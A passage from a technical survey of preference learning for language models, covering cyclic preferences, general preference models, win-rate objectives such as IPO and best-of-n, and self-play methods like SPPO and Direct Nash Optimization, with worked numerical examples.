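| 8B | GPM, two planes | 91.60% | 91.08% |
| 8B | GPM, four planes | 91.90% | not tested |

GPM's results barely changed, but the smaller Bradley-Terry model improved by almost five points. At 2B, the advantage of GPM with one plane fell from 5.5 points to 1.2. One reason may be the number that divides the score in training, which Zhang and colleagues tuned for GPM but do not list for Bradley-Terry. Huang and colleagues used 0.1 for every model.

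The main reported accuracies also come from testing four different numbers of planes on the benchmark itself and choosing the best. Adding planes does not always raise accuracy, and the 2B model falls from 82.29% with three planes to 81.00% with four. At 8B, GPM gains five points on ordinary chat prompts but loses one on reasoning, where Bradley-Terry scores 96.47%. Umer and colleagues, who train policies on the planes' separate scores, chose three planes because accuracy on this training data levels off there. They describe the planes as roughly contrasting helpfulness with verbosity, accuracy with fluency, and safety with directness, and say the best number of planes depends on the data.

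### Why one pair per prompt cannot reveal a cycle

A cycle needs at least three responses to the same prompt, and RewardBench has two per prompt. Whichever response is labeled better, a scalar reward can give it a 1 and the other a 0. A Bradley-Terry model could therefore score 100% on RewardBench, so its errors there can't come from its inability to represent cycles.

GPM's advantage must have another source. Its extra outputs may make training easier or help it generalize to new prompts, and its prompt-dependent scales may also help. Zhang and colleagues' ablations, which remove one part at a time, support this kind of explanation. With unit-length vectors, the prompt-dependent scales raised the 8B model's score by 0.3 to 1.3 points at all four vector dimensions. With those scales in place, normalizing the vectors to unit length also helped the 8B model at all four dimensions, but it helped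 the 2B model at only one. Without the scales, normalizing lowered the 8B model's score at three of the four dimensions. These choices have nothing to do with cycles, yet they change the score by about as much as the 8B model's whole advantage over Bradley-Terry.

RewardBench 2 has four responses to most prompts, but it measures only whether the model ranks a correct response above incorrect ones, which a scalar reward can also do perfectly. A test of whether representing cycles helps would need the same population of raters to compare every pair among at least three responses. It would then hold out some pairs and check whether a model that can represent cycles predicts them better than an equally large model that can't. Even three responses are not always enough, as *LFQA-HP-1M* points out, because if B beats both A and C, no result between A and C can complete a cycle.

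### Separating the ranking from the cycles

Real preferences probably rank good answers above bad ones but contain some cycles among answers of similar quality. GPM has to fit both patterns with the same vectors. Huang and colleagues prove that one plane can't represent both a cycle and a response that beats every member of it. The dominant response beats only responses within the 180 degrees ahead of it, and responses within a half-circle have a consistent order, so they can't form a cycle.

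Two planes are enough to represent both a cycle and a dominant response, with the cycle in one plane and the dominant response's advantage in the other. Huang and colleagues state that for any fixed number of planes, some cycle cannot be represented together with a dominant response. But their proof fixes the cycle's vectors in advance, with identical positions in every plane. If the vectors can be chosen freely, one plane can represent the same cycle, which leaves another for the dominant response.

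Their alternative, the Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model (HRC), adds a Bradley-Terry reward to a GPM score:

s(y beats y') = r(y) − r(y') + (GPM score of y against y')

A result from game theory motivates the design. Any table of log-odds splits into a ranking part, in which each response's score is its average log-odds against all responses, and a remainder that averages to zero for every response. For the running example, the averages, counting each response's zero against itself, are −0.60 for a, 0.15 for b and 0.45 for c:

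| | Log-odds | Ranking part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 0.41 | −0.74 | 1.15 |
| b over c | 0.85 | −0.30 | 1.15 |
| c over a | 2.20 | 1.05 | 1.15 |

The cyclic part is the same for every pair, so three unit vectors 120 degrees apart can represent it. HRC therefore fits the example exactly with one plane and a reward, while GPM with unit vectors needs two planes.

The cyclic part of the table depends on how the average weights the responses as well as on the raters' preferences. If the weights come from the log-odds equilibrium instead of being equal, every response's average is zero and the whole table counts as cyclic.

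HRC's training doesn't enforce the split either. The GPM part is purely cyclic only if its vectors average to zero. In one trained model, Huang and colleagues measured an average of about (0.13, −0.51), about half the length of a single vector, and they concede that the GPM part may be capturing some of the ranking.

A direct test built from UltraFeedback adds a fourth response that beats every member of a constructed cycle. Accuracy rose from 50% to about 75% as the models learned to recognize the dominant response, then towards 100% for those that learned the cycle. HRC reached 75% sooner than a two-plane GPM and ended with higher accuracy, while a one-plane GPM never learned the cycle. This supports the argument for a separate reward, but the labels were again artificial.

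On RewardBench 2 the differences are small:

| Preference model | 2B | 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 55.93% | 70.10% |
| GPM, one plane | 55.32% | 70.08% |
| GPM, two planes | 56.40% | 69.69% |
| HRC, one plane and a reward | 57.63% | 70.95% |
| HRC, two planes and a reward | 57.12% | 70.67% |

At 8B, GPM is no better than Bradley-Terry here, and HRC's advantage over Bradley-Terry is less than a point. Removing the unit-length rule from the larger HRC raised its score to 71.25%, above every model in the table, so design details matter as much as the added reward. Huang and colleagues emphasize prompts with several equally valid answers, where HRC scored 74.51% at 8B and the best other model scored 73.53%. All scores in that category are multiples of 1/102, which suggests that it has 102 prompts and that HRC got one more right than the best other model.

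### Several consistent orderings

A model can also represent a cycle as the result of several consistent orderings, like those of the three raters in the first section. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* applies this idea to language models' choices. The researchers asked seven open-weight models to choose one item from every pair in four sets of 50: jokes, cities (which is larger), isotopes (which has the longer half-life) and people in a moral dilemma (whom a runaway car should hit). They varied the wording of the question, the order of the items and their labels.

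The first check was whether a single ordering plus random noise could explain the choices. If it could, and A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A would beat C at least as often as the higher of those two rates. Choices can break this rule without forming a cycle, for example when A beats B with probability 0.7, B beats C with probability 0.7, and A beats C with probability 0.6.

The researchers compared the average violation with simulations from a single ordering, in which the win probability could depend on the gap between items in any monotone way. In nearly all cases, the violations were too large for a single ordering to produce. They remained significant with the wording and the order of the items held fixed, so these inconsistencies are not just order effects.

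Their model then allows up to five orderings. For each comparison it draws ordering k with probability π_k. With probability α_k it flips a coin, and otherwise it applies the Bradley-Terry formula to that ordering's scores θ:

P(i beats j) = sum over k of π_k [α_k/2 + (1 − α_k) σ(θ_ik − θ_jk)]

where σ is the logistic function. Each ordering is transitive, but the mixture need not be. Three equally likely orderings with widely spaced scores reproduce the 2/3 cycle from the first section almost exactly. No such mixture can reproduce the running example, though, because some of its raters must make cyclic choices. GPM has no such limit. A mixture is therefore the better choice if cycles come only from combining consistent people, while GPM also covers people whose own choices are cyclic.

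The researchers measured the effective number of orderings, which is 1 when one ordering has all the weight and 5 when five share it equally. For the moral dilemmas, this number was 2.6 for the human choices. The largest group, with 59% of the weight, spared children and pregnant women, and another, with 26%, spared doctors and executives. Gemma 4 31B had a single ordering, similar to the largest human group's, while DeepSeek-R1 14B had an effective number of 4.9.

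A model can have several orderings without having several sets of values. On city sizes, DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its orderings and 41st in its main one. Denver is the 19th-largest US city, so the differences between these orderings reflect confusion about a fact. The highest counts of orderings are also the least reliable, because the method recovered up to four orderings well in tests on simulated data but did worse with five. Several of the reported counts are above four.

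The researchers also hid a fifth of the item pairs at a time and predicted them from the rest. The mixture matched or beat a single Bradley-Terry ordering in most cases, with the largest gains on half-lives and moral dilemmas and little or no gain on city sizes and jokes. They attribute the small gains to models having nearly one ordering on those tasks, but estimate that four of the seven models have between 2.2 and 4.9 orderings on city sizes. On that task, the extra orderings seem to fit the observed choices without predicting the hidden ones much better.

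Pairwise choices also leave the orderings partly undetermined. If half of a population ranks A above B above C and the other half ranks them in reverse, every pair splits evenly, as it would if all six rankings were equally common. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes a general result that identifying hidden types of rater requires rankings of three or more responses. Assuming each ordering follows the Bradley-Terry formula narrows the possibilities, but the orderings the model finds then depend on that assumption. The researchers acknowledge that noise correlated across items could look like several orderings, and that they have no independent check on the ones they found.

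The mixture also cannot be used directly as a training signal for a language model, because it scores only a fixed list of items and the model keeps producing new responses that no one has compared. Using it this way would require a network that reads a new response and outputs one score for each ordering.

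## Maximizing the win rate against a fixed reference policy

A preference model predicts which of two responses raters would choose. The simplest way to turn these predictions into a policy is to train the policy to beat one fixed opponent. The objective uses the preference probabilities directly, so it doesn't assume that a reward explains them.

### The objective and its solution

Let μ be the opponent, a policy that stays the same throughout training. The objective is to maximize

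(average of P(y beats y') over y drawn from π and y' drawn from μ) − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref)

*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) keeps the opponent μ separate from the reference policy π_ref. Developers often use the same policy for both.

Write w(y) for the average probability that y beats a response drawn from μ. The solution is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(w(y)/τ) / Z

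where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. To see why, substitute π* into the objective, which then equals τ log Z − τ KL(π ‖ π*) for every policy π. The first term is a constant, and the second is largest when π equals π*.

This is the reward-model solution from the first section with the win rate w(y) as the reward. The method accepts cyclic preferences as input, but it averages them into one number per response, so the cycle is lost.

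If the opponent is the reference policy, the solution wins against it at least half the time on average. Staying at π_ref would give a regularized objective of exactly 1/2, so the solution's objective is at least 1/2 and its win rate is at least 1/2 + τ KL(π* ‖ π_ref). This guarantee may be enough for a developer who wants to replace a deployed model with a better one.

### How the answer depends on the opponent

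In the running example (a beats b with probability 0.6, b beats c with 0.7, c beats a with 0.9), the best response to a uniform opponent is c, which wins 57% of the time. Against an opponent that always answers c, the best response is b, which wins 70% of the time. The table gives the full solutions for a uniform reference policy and τ = 0.1:

| Opponent | a | b | c | Win rate against the strongest single response |
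|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.52 | 40% (against b) |
| Always a | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 31% (against b) |
| Always b | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 27% (against c) |
| Always c | 0.00 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 46% (against a) |
| Von Neumann winner | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 43% (against c) |

The first policy beats its uniform opponent 54% of the time, as intended, but loses 60% of the time to a policy that always answers b. All the win rates in the last row are equal, so training against the von Neumann winner leaves the policy at its reference.

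Maximizing the win rate against a fixed opponent can also favour the wrong response when preferences contain no cycle. In the five-rater colour example, blue is the Condorcet winner, but red has the higher win rate against a uniform opponent (0.63 versus 0.57). Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, prove that no opponent chosen in advance gives the Condorcet winner the highest probability for every set of preferences.

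They also prove that for each particular set of preferences with a Condorcet winner, some opponent gives that winner the highest win rate. An opponent that nearly always plays the Condorcet winner is enough, because the winner then scores about 1/2 and everything else scores less. In the colour example, blue has the highest win rate if the opponent plays it more than 60% of the time and splits the rest evenly among the other colours. But developers would need to know or estimate the winner before choosing the opponent.

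### When one opponent is enough

The choice of reference policy matters much less if preferences fit one reward. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a higher-scoring response is more likely to beat any given opponent, so the same response is best against all of them. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, prove this for any increasing function of the preference probability. Chen and colleagues show that the whole order is preserved under a weaker condition, which is that whenever i ranks above j and j above k, raters prefer i to k at least as strongly as they prefer i to j or j to k. The exact probabilities still depend on the opponent, because the gaps between win rates do.

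A fixed opponent is also easier to train against, because developers can sample its responses once and reuse them throughout training. The objective has a single maximum, whereas in a game the target moves whenever the opponent improves. Munos and colleagues included a policy trained this way as a baseline in their summarization experiment, which a later section covers.

Zhang and Ranganath make a more general argument for win rates. They require an evaluation to agree with raters when each policy always gives a single answer, and to weight prompts and responses by how often they occur. They prove that the only evaluations meeting both requirements are average win rates against some opponent, possibly with an increasing function applied to each preference probability. But their result doesn't determine which opponent to use, and when preferences are cyclic, the choice of opponent determines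 which policy scores best.

### Identity Preference Optimization

Computing w(y) for every response during training is expensive. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, found a way to reach the same solution from logged pairs, with no preference model and no reinforcement learning. They call it Identity Preference Optimization (IPO). For two responses, define

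h(y, y') = log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − log(π(y')/π_ref(y'))

which measures how much more training has raised the probability of y than that of y'. For a logged pair in which the rater chose y_w over y_l, the loss is

(h(y_w, y_l) − 1/(2τ))²

The loss pulls h towards 1/(2τ) when y wins and towards −1/(2τ) when it loses, so the average target for a pair is its margin divided by 2τ. In the running example with τ = 0.1, the targets are 1 for a over b, 2 for b over c and 4 for c over a. No policy can meet all three, because the values of h around a loop must sum to zero and these sum to 7. If the log contains every pair equally often, the best fit subtracts 7/3 from each:

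| Pair | Target for h | Fitted h |
|---|---|---|
| a over b | 1 | −1.33 |
| b over c | 2 | −0.33 |
| c over a | 4 | 1.67 |

With a uniform reference policy, these fitted values give probabilities of 0.10, 0.38 and 0.52, the same as in the first row of the earlier table.

The match with win rates holds in general. At the minimum of the loss, the errors for each response must average to zero, so the average of h(y, y') over y' equals y's average target, (w(y) − 1/2)/τ. Subtracting the same equation for another response gives h(y, y') = (w(y) − w(y'))/τ, which matches the exact solution. This derivation requires both responses in each pair to be drawn independently from μ, so the win rates are measured against whichever policy generated the logged responses, even if the developer didn't intend that.

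The log also has to cover every response the reference policy can produce. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give an example with three possible responses, of which the log contains only the first two. The loss then fixes the ratio between the probabilities of those two responses but doesn't constrain the probability of the third, so infinitely many policies minimize it.

### Bounded win rates and unbounded log-odds

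IPO belongs to a family of objectives that replace P(y beats y') with an increasing function of it. If that function is the log-odds and the Bradley-Terry model holds, the solution is the same as for reward-model training and DPO. Log-odds give much more weight than win rates to changes in near-certain preferences. Raising a preference probability from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 0.009 to a win rate and 2.3 to the log-odds, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.1 to a win rate and 0.4 to the log-odds.

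Suppose raters always prefer y₁ to y₂. The log-odds are infinite, so DPO gives y₂ a probability of zero however large the KL penalty's weight τ is. IPO instead uses the win rates, which are 3/4 and 1/4 against a uniform opponent. If the reference policy is also uniform, IPO gives y₁ a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−1/(2τ))), which is 62% at τ = 1 and 99% at τ = 0.1.

This matters because small samples can make preferences look certain. If 80% of raters prefer one response, three raters will all choose it about half the time, and a pair with a single rater always looks unanimous. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that ordinary reward-model training suffers less from this than DPO, because developers regularize the reward model, which keeps its scores finite, and DPO has no separate reward model to regularize.

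The IPO paper compares DPO and IPO on three responses, with one comparison per pair and a consistent order. DPO put all the probability on the top response at every value of τ tested, while IPO stayed close to the uniform reference when τ was large. The paper does not test a cyclic version of this dataset.

Their last example does contain a cycle. Response y₁ beats y₂ with probability 0.99, y₂ beats y₃ with 0.75, y₃ beats y₁ with 0.75, and y₄ beats each of the others with 0.75. At τ = 0.1, IPO favoured y₄ and DPO favoured y₁, which they attribute to the 0.99 probability. That explanation is doubtful, because the scores that minimize a Bradley-Terry loss on evenly sampled pairs put the responses in the same order as their average win rates, as the second section showed, and y₄'s average is 0.69 against 0.50 for y₁. DPO's exact solution should therefore favour y₄ as well, so the reported result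 probably comes from how the pairs were sampled or from incomplete training.

### Best-of-n sampling

A developer can also raise the win rate without training. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the reference policy, scores them with a reward model and returns the highest-scoring one.

Best-of-n has a win rate of at most n/(n+1) against the reference policy, where a response wins if its reward is higher. If we draw n + 1 responses from the reference policy and give n of them to best-of-n, the remaining response has the highest reward with probability 1/(n+1) when there are no ties. Best-of-n then wins with probability n/(n+1), and ties can only lower this win rate.

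To compute the KL divergence of best-of-n from the reference policy, let u be the share of reference responses with a lower reward than a response y. If no single response is likely, u is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 under the reference policy, and best-of-n multiplies the probability of y by n·uⁿ⁻¹. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over best-of-n responses gives a KL divergence of log n − (n−1)/n. For n = 4, the win rate is 0.8 and the KL divergence is 1.386 − 0.75, or about 0.64.

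Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the KL formula, which many papers treated as exact, is only an upper bound. If a prompt has just two equally likely responses, best-of-4 returns the better one 15 times in 16, for a win rate of 0.72 and a KL divergence of 0.46. As n grows, the win rate approaches 0.75 and the KL divergence approaches log 2 (0.69), while the formula's value grows without limit. If every response has a probability of at most δ, the win rate falls short of n/(n+1) by at most (n−1)δ/2. For best-of-4 with δ = 1%, the shortfall is at most 0.015.

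Best-of-n comes very close to the highest win rate that any policy can reach at the same KL divergence. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, prove that the best policy multiplies each response's probability by a factor proportional to exp(cu) for some constant c. This is the solution from the start of this section, with c = 1/τ and u as the win rate. Their formulas give a win rate of

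1/(1 − e⁻ᶜ) − 1/c

and a KL divergence of c times that win rate minus log((eᶜ − 1)/c). The KL divergence matches that of best-of-4 when c is about 4.9, and the win rate is then 0.804, against 0.800 for best-of-4. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves a related result for rewards, that best-of-n approaches the KL-constrained optimum in the limit.

Other ways of selecting samples give a lower win rate than best-of-n at the same KL divergence. Beirami and colleagues compare best-of-n with "rewind-and-repeat", which samples until a response's reward passes a threshold. If a share q of reference responses pass, the win rate is 1 − q/2 and the KL divergence is log(1/q). At best-of-4's KL divergence, that gives a win rate of about 0.74. With an average of four samples per answer, rewind-and-repeat reaches a win rate of 0.875, which is higher than best-of-4's, but its KL divergence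 rises to 1.39.

All these figures assume that the reward model ranks responses as raters would. Suppose 1% of the reference policy's responses are terrible but the reward model ranks them highest. The model still orders about 98% of random pairs correctly, but best-of-4 returns a terrible response 4% of the time, and best-of-500 more than 99% of the time. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, prove that best-of-n is nevertheless an optimal way to raise the win rate if the reward model orders most random pairs correctly and the developer tunes n. They also propose a version that penalizes making responses far likelier than they are under the reference policy, and prove that its performance does not decay as n grows.

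### Choosing the best sample when preferences form a cycle

These proofs rank responses by a reward. With cyclic preferences, the "best" of several samples needs a definition, as in the second section. For two samples there is no difficulty, because a rater can simply pick one. Zhang and Ranganath prove that, for any preferences, the resulting win rate against the reference policy is

1/2 + 2 × (variance of w(y) over responses from the reference policy)

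If the better response always wins and exact ties are negligible, w(y) is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Its variance is then 1/12 and the win rate is 2/3, which is n/(n+1) for n = 2. In the running example with a uniform reference policy, the variance is only 0.005 and the win rate is 51%.

With three samples, a, b and c may all appear. Counting wins among them then gives a tie, and the winner of a knockout tournament depends on which pair is compared first. Ranking instead by w(y), each sample's average win rate against the reference policy, fits this section's objective. With this ranking, best-of-4 returns c 80% of the time, b 19% and a 1%.

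Best-of-4's win rate is 55.8%, far below 80%, because the bound n/(n+1) assumes that the higher-ranked response always wins. In the example, even c wins only 57% of the time against a uniform opponent. Best-of-4 is still nearly optimal, since the best possible win rate at the same KL divergence (0.56) is 55.9%.

Whether cycles matter in practice depends on the judge and the task. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) uses language models to compare candidate solutions. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, a majority of judges preferred a correct solution to an incorrect one 89.5% of the time for solutions by Gemini 3.1 Pro and 85.6% for GPT-5.2. Most, but not all, triples of solutions were transitive. Counting wins over all pairs did slightly better than a knockout tournament, which needs far fewer comparisons. Mathematics favours transitivity because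 correct solutions have an advantage over incorrect ones that doesn't depend on raters' tastes.

### Training a model for best-of-n use

Best-of-n requires n samples for every answer. Gui and colleagues avoid this by training a model to imitate the best-of-n distribution, using the best and worst of each set of samples.

If developers plan to sample several answers at deployment and select one, a policy trained to win with a single sample may not be the best choice. In *InfAlign*, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024) train the policy to maximize its win rate after selection, with the same selection step applied to the reference policy. They prove that the best policy still has the form π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/τ), where R is a transformed reward that depends on the selection method. Without selection, R(y) is the win rate w(y), and the objective is the same as IPO's.

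Their algorithm has three steps:

1. For each prompt, it scores 100 responses from the reference policy with a reward model and estimates w(y) as the share of them that y outscores.
2. It transforms the result. For best-of-4 they use exp(10w), which rewards gains among the top responses far more than gains among mediocre ones. For worst-of-n, which models an attacker who keeps trying until the model misbehaves, they use −exp(−10w), which mostly penalizes the worst responses.
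3. It trains the policy on the transformed reward with ordinary reinforcement learning.

Tests on PaLM 2, a Google language model, used a larger version of the model as the judge. Compared with the best existing methods, best-of-4 win rates rose by up to 3% on helpfulness and 8% on summaries, and worst-of-4 win rates rose by up to 5% on harmlessness. The judge agreed with human choices only 76% to 78% of the time, so the smaller gains may not hold with human judges. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (2026) extends the approach to other procedures, such as self-consistency, which samples several answers and keeps the most common one.

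InfAlign estimates w(y) from a scalar reward. A general preference model could instead estimate it by comparing y with the 100 stored responses. But the choice of transformation would need new analysis, because the best-of-n proofs assume that a single ranking determines every comparison.

### How well win-rate training works in practice

Zhang and Ranganath trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, to beat its own starting version. Across two datasets, they tested 72 combinations of payoff, KL penalty strength and source of preference probabilities. An oracle model both supplied the preference labels and judged the results. Win rates ranged from 34% to 70%, and in 19 combinations the trained model lost to the one it started from.

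The plain win probability failed in 2 of 24 combinations, compared with 8 for the log-odds and 9 for the logarithm of the win probability. However, no payoff was consistently best, and the differences were not statistically significant. Giving the training algorithm the oracle's own preferences did not reliably help either. The final training loss predicted the win rate much better than any of these choices did, so Zhang and Ranganath conclude that the main obstacle is optimization and recommend training with several random seeds.

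## Self-play methods that approach the von Neumann winner

Self-play trains a policy against its own current version, because training against a fixed opponent gives a result that depends on that opponent. The average of the policies produced during training approaches the von Neumann winner. When preferences are cyclic, however, the current policy can circle the winner and drift away from it.

### Why one learner is enough

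The standard way to solve a zero-sum game is to run two no-regret algorithms against each other, as Dudík and colleagues did with sparring EXP4.P. An algorithm is no-regret if its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, whatever the losses. With language models, running two learners means holding two large networks in memory, and networks that train against each other are often unstable. Swamy and colleagues prove that the preference game needs only one learner.

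Suppose two copies of the same algorithm start from the same mix of options. Because the margins are antisymmetric, each copy's loss for an option y is minus y's margin against the other copy's mix. When the mixes are equal, the losses are too, so both copies make the same update and their mixes stay equal, which makes the second copy redundant.

The resulting theorem concerns the average mix (p₁ + … + p_T)/T. Its distance from a von Neumann winner, measured by the duality gap, is at most 2Reg(T)/T, where Reg(T) is the algorithm's regret after T rounds. A direct calculation shows why:

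1. In every round the learner plays against itself, so its margin is 0 and its total over all rounds is 0.
2. An option y played in every round would have collected its margin against p₁, then p₂, and so on. The total is T times y's margin against the average mix.
3. Regret is the largest such total minus the learner's own total of 0. The strongest opponent's margin against the average is therefore Reg(T)/T, and the duality gap is twice that.

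For the multiplicative update described below, Swamy and colleagues bound the gap after T updates by 8√(log n / T), where n is the number of options. The bound grows slowly with n, but language models have a great many options. If responses have 500 tokens (word pieces) from a vocabulary of 100,000, log n is about 5,800, and guaranteeing a gap of 0.1 takes about 37 million updates. Practical runs use three to six large updates. Starting from a trained model instead of a uniform policy helps, but the worst-case bound is almost uninformative for these runs.

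Convergence is faster when one of the n options is clearly best. If that option's margin over every other exceeds Δ, and no margin among the others exceeds Δ, the gap shrinks in proportion to n/(ΔT), up to logarithmic factors, instead of 1/√T. The factor n delays this advantage. With 1,000 options and Δ = 0.2, the faster rate overtakes the slower one only after about 3.6 million rounds, ignoring constants. The condition also excludes many ordinary rankings. For example, no value of Δ works if the best option beats the runner-up by 0.2 and the runner-up beats a third option by 0.6. Swamy and colleagues prove a more general version of this result in an appendix.

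### The multiplicative update

Write w_t(y) for the average probability that y beats a response drawn from the current policy π_t. The multiplicative update is

π_{t+1}(y) = π_t(y) exp(η w_t(y)) / Z_t

where η is the step size and Z_t makes the probabilities sum to 1. This is the previous section's solution with τ = 1/η and the current policy as both opponent and reference. Responses that beat the current policy gain probability, and the win rates then change because the opponent has changed. Some papers use margins in place of win rates, which doubles the effective step size.

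In the running example, a beats b with probability 0.6, b beats c with 0.7 and c beats a with 0.9, and the von Neumann winner is 2/7 a, 4/7 b and 1/7 c. Against a uniform policy the win rates are 0.40, 0.53 and 0.57. With η = 1, the first update gives about 0.30, 0.34 and 0.36, and the second gives 0.27, 0.36 and 0.37. As c becomes more common, b gains because it beats c. Then a gains because it beats b, and finally c returns because it beats a. One lap takes about 70 updates:

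| Updates | Current policy (a, b, c) | Strongest opponent's win rate | Average policy so far (a, b, c) | Strongest opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 57% | 33%, 33%, 33% | 57% |
| 10 | 11%, 56%, 33% | 56% | 20%, 43%, 37% | 55% |
| 26 | 11%, 83%, 6% | 56% | 14%, 62%, 25% | 54% |
| 40 | 28%, 70%, 2% | 56% | 16%, 67%, 17% | 52% |
| 60 | 61%, 30%, 9% | 68% | 26%, 61%, 13% | 51% |
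| 70 | 33%, 26%, 40% | 58% | 29%, 56%, 14% | 51% |

After 70 updates, the average policy's probability for each response is within about one percentage point of the von Neumann winner's. The current policy is back near its starting point and is slightly easier to beat than the uniform policy. A developer who stopped after 60 updates and kept the current policy would have a model that loses to c 68% of the time.

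In principle, a developer could deploy the average by storing every version of the model and picking one at random for each prompt. Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Nash Optimization*, call this unrealistic.

Swamy and colleagues saw the same circling in a simulated robot. Their algorithm, SPO, keeps a queue of 10 to 100 recent attempts at a task and uses each new attempt's win rate against the queue as the reward for an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. In one test, the preferences formed a cycle over the robot's walking direction. As training went on, the robot's final positions moved around full circles, so the even coverage of directions that the von Neumann winner requires came from training as a whole.

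### Why the current policy drifts outward

The circle in the example also widens. The KL divergence of the current policy from the von Neumann winner, KL(p* ‖ π_t), rises from 0.14 at the start to 0.25 after one lap. Substituting the update into the definition gives the change at each step:

KL(p* ‖ π_{t+1}) − KL(p* ‖ π_t) = log Z_t − η × (win rate of p* against π_t)

When the winner p* gives weight to every option, it ties with every policy, so the last term is η/2. Z_t is the average of exp(η w_t(y)) over responses from π_t. Since π_t wins half the time against itself, the average of w_t(y) over the same responses is 1/2. The exponential function is convex, so log Z_t is at least η/2, with equality only when every response has the same win rate. The distance therefore grows at every step unless the policy is an equilibrium.

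Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, prove this for zero-sum games in general. Play moves away from any equilibrium that uses all the options and towards the boundary, where some options have almost no probability. If no equilibrium uses all the options, the probabilities of the unneeded ones fall towards zero and play drifts outward in the same way among the rest. The result also holds for related algorithms such as gradient descent, and for decreasing step sizes, which slow the drift but don't reverse it.

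The average can still be good when play drifts outward. The theory behind the average usually requires the step size to shrink as the number of rounds grows, but the average in the example settles with the step fixed at 1. Bailey and Piliouras (2019) prove in *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games* that, for gradient descent in games with two options per player, regret still grows more slowly than the number of rounds when the step size is fixed. Their proof relies on play moving outward. Other algorithms make the final policy itself converge, such as the optimistic multiplicative update analysed in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (2025).

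### Self-Play Preference Optimization

The multiplicative update needs the probability of every possible response, which nobody can compute for a language model. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, turn it into a regression problem. They chose the same name as Swamy and colleagues and use the abbreviation SPPO to distinguish their method from SPO. Taking the logarithm of the update gives

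log(π_{t+1}(y)/π_t(y)) = η w_t(y) − log Z_t

The right-hand side is a target for how much training should change the log-probability of y. SPPO draws responses from π_t and minimizes the squared difference between the two sides. One round has four steps:

1. Sample K responses to each prompt from the current policy.
2. Use a preference model to estimate the probability that each response beats each of the others.
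3. Average these probabilities to estimate w_t(y) for each response.
4. Train the policy to minimize (log(π(y)/π_t(y)) − η(w_t(y) − 1/2))², averaged over the sampled responses.

Step 4 replaces log Z_t with the constant η/2. Estimating log Z_t accurately would take more samples and many more comparisons. Wu and colleagues justify the constant by assuming that each comparison is equally likely to be a certain win or a certain loss. With many samples, every response then wins about half the time, and log Z_t approaches η/2.

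In general η/2 is a lower bound, by the convexity argument above. The error equals the increase in KL divergence in the example, and it is at most η²/8 because win rates lie between 0 and 1. With η = 1 and a uniform start, the three target probabilities sum to 1.003, so the approximation has little effect. With η = 10 they sum to 1.24. No policy can meet targets that sum to more than 1, so the regression can only fit them approximately, and the result may not match the multiplicative update.

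The constant does have an advantage over losses that compare two responses. IPO, for example, constrains only the difference between the two log-probability changes. If the target difference is 1, a policy can meet it by lowering the winner's log-probability by 1 and the loser's by 2, which makes both responses less likely and shifts probability to responses that nobody compared. With η = 1 and a certain preference, SPPO instead pushes the winner's log-probability up by 1/2 and the loser's down by 1/2. Wu and colleagues argue that this matters most when there are few comparisons per prompt.

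Under their theorem, the duality gap of the average policy shrinks as 1/√T if η shrinks at the same rate. The theorem assumes the exact normalizer, exact win rates and realizability, meaning that the network can represent the exact solution of every round's regression. It does not cover the practical loss, which uses the constant and K samples, or the last round's policy, which is the one developers usually keep. SPO's practical version also returns a single policy, the one that scores best on validation data.

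### Direct Nash Optimization

Rosset and colleagues remove the normalizer instead of approximating it. For two responses y₁ and y₂, the multiplicative update implies

log(π_{t+1}(y₁)/π_t(y₁)) − log(π_{t+1}(y₂)/π_t(y₂)) = η (w_t(y₁) − w_t(y₂))

because log Z_t is the same for both and cancels. Direct Nash Optimization (DNO) divides both sides by η and passes them through the logistic function, which turns each into a number between 0 and 1. It then trains the policy so that the left-hand number predicts the right-hand one, using the cross-entropy loss of an ordinary reward model. In the first update of the example, w_t is 0.53 for b and 0.40 for a, so the loss is smallest when b becomes exp(0.13), or 1.14, times as likely as a. This matches the 0.34 and 0.30 above.

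The two responses in each pair can come from any source, including a stronger model, as long as they cover the responses that matter. Rosset and colleagues bound the squared distance between the learned policy and the exact update by a quantity proportional to 1/N, where N is the number of pairs. The bound also depends on how well the pairs cover the two policies, and again assumes realizability.

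Rosset and colleagues also stress that after each exact update, the new policy beats the old one, winning at least 1/2 + KL(π_{t+1} ‖ π_t)/η of the time. This is the guarantee from the previous section, applied once per round, and they use it to argue that it matters less in practice that the current policy doesn't converge. But when preferences are cyclic, a series of such improvements can produce a policy that loses to an earlier one. In the table above, every policy beats its predecessor, yet the policy after 70 updates wins only 47% of the time against the policy after 26.

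The practical version changes more than the loss. In each round it:

1. samples several responses per prompt, five by default, and adds one from a stronger "teacher" model;
2. has a language model judge rate all of them;
3. keeps only pairs whose ratings differ by a wide margin, and mixes in some pairs from earlier rounds;
4. trains with the DPO loss, with the current policy as the reference.

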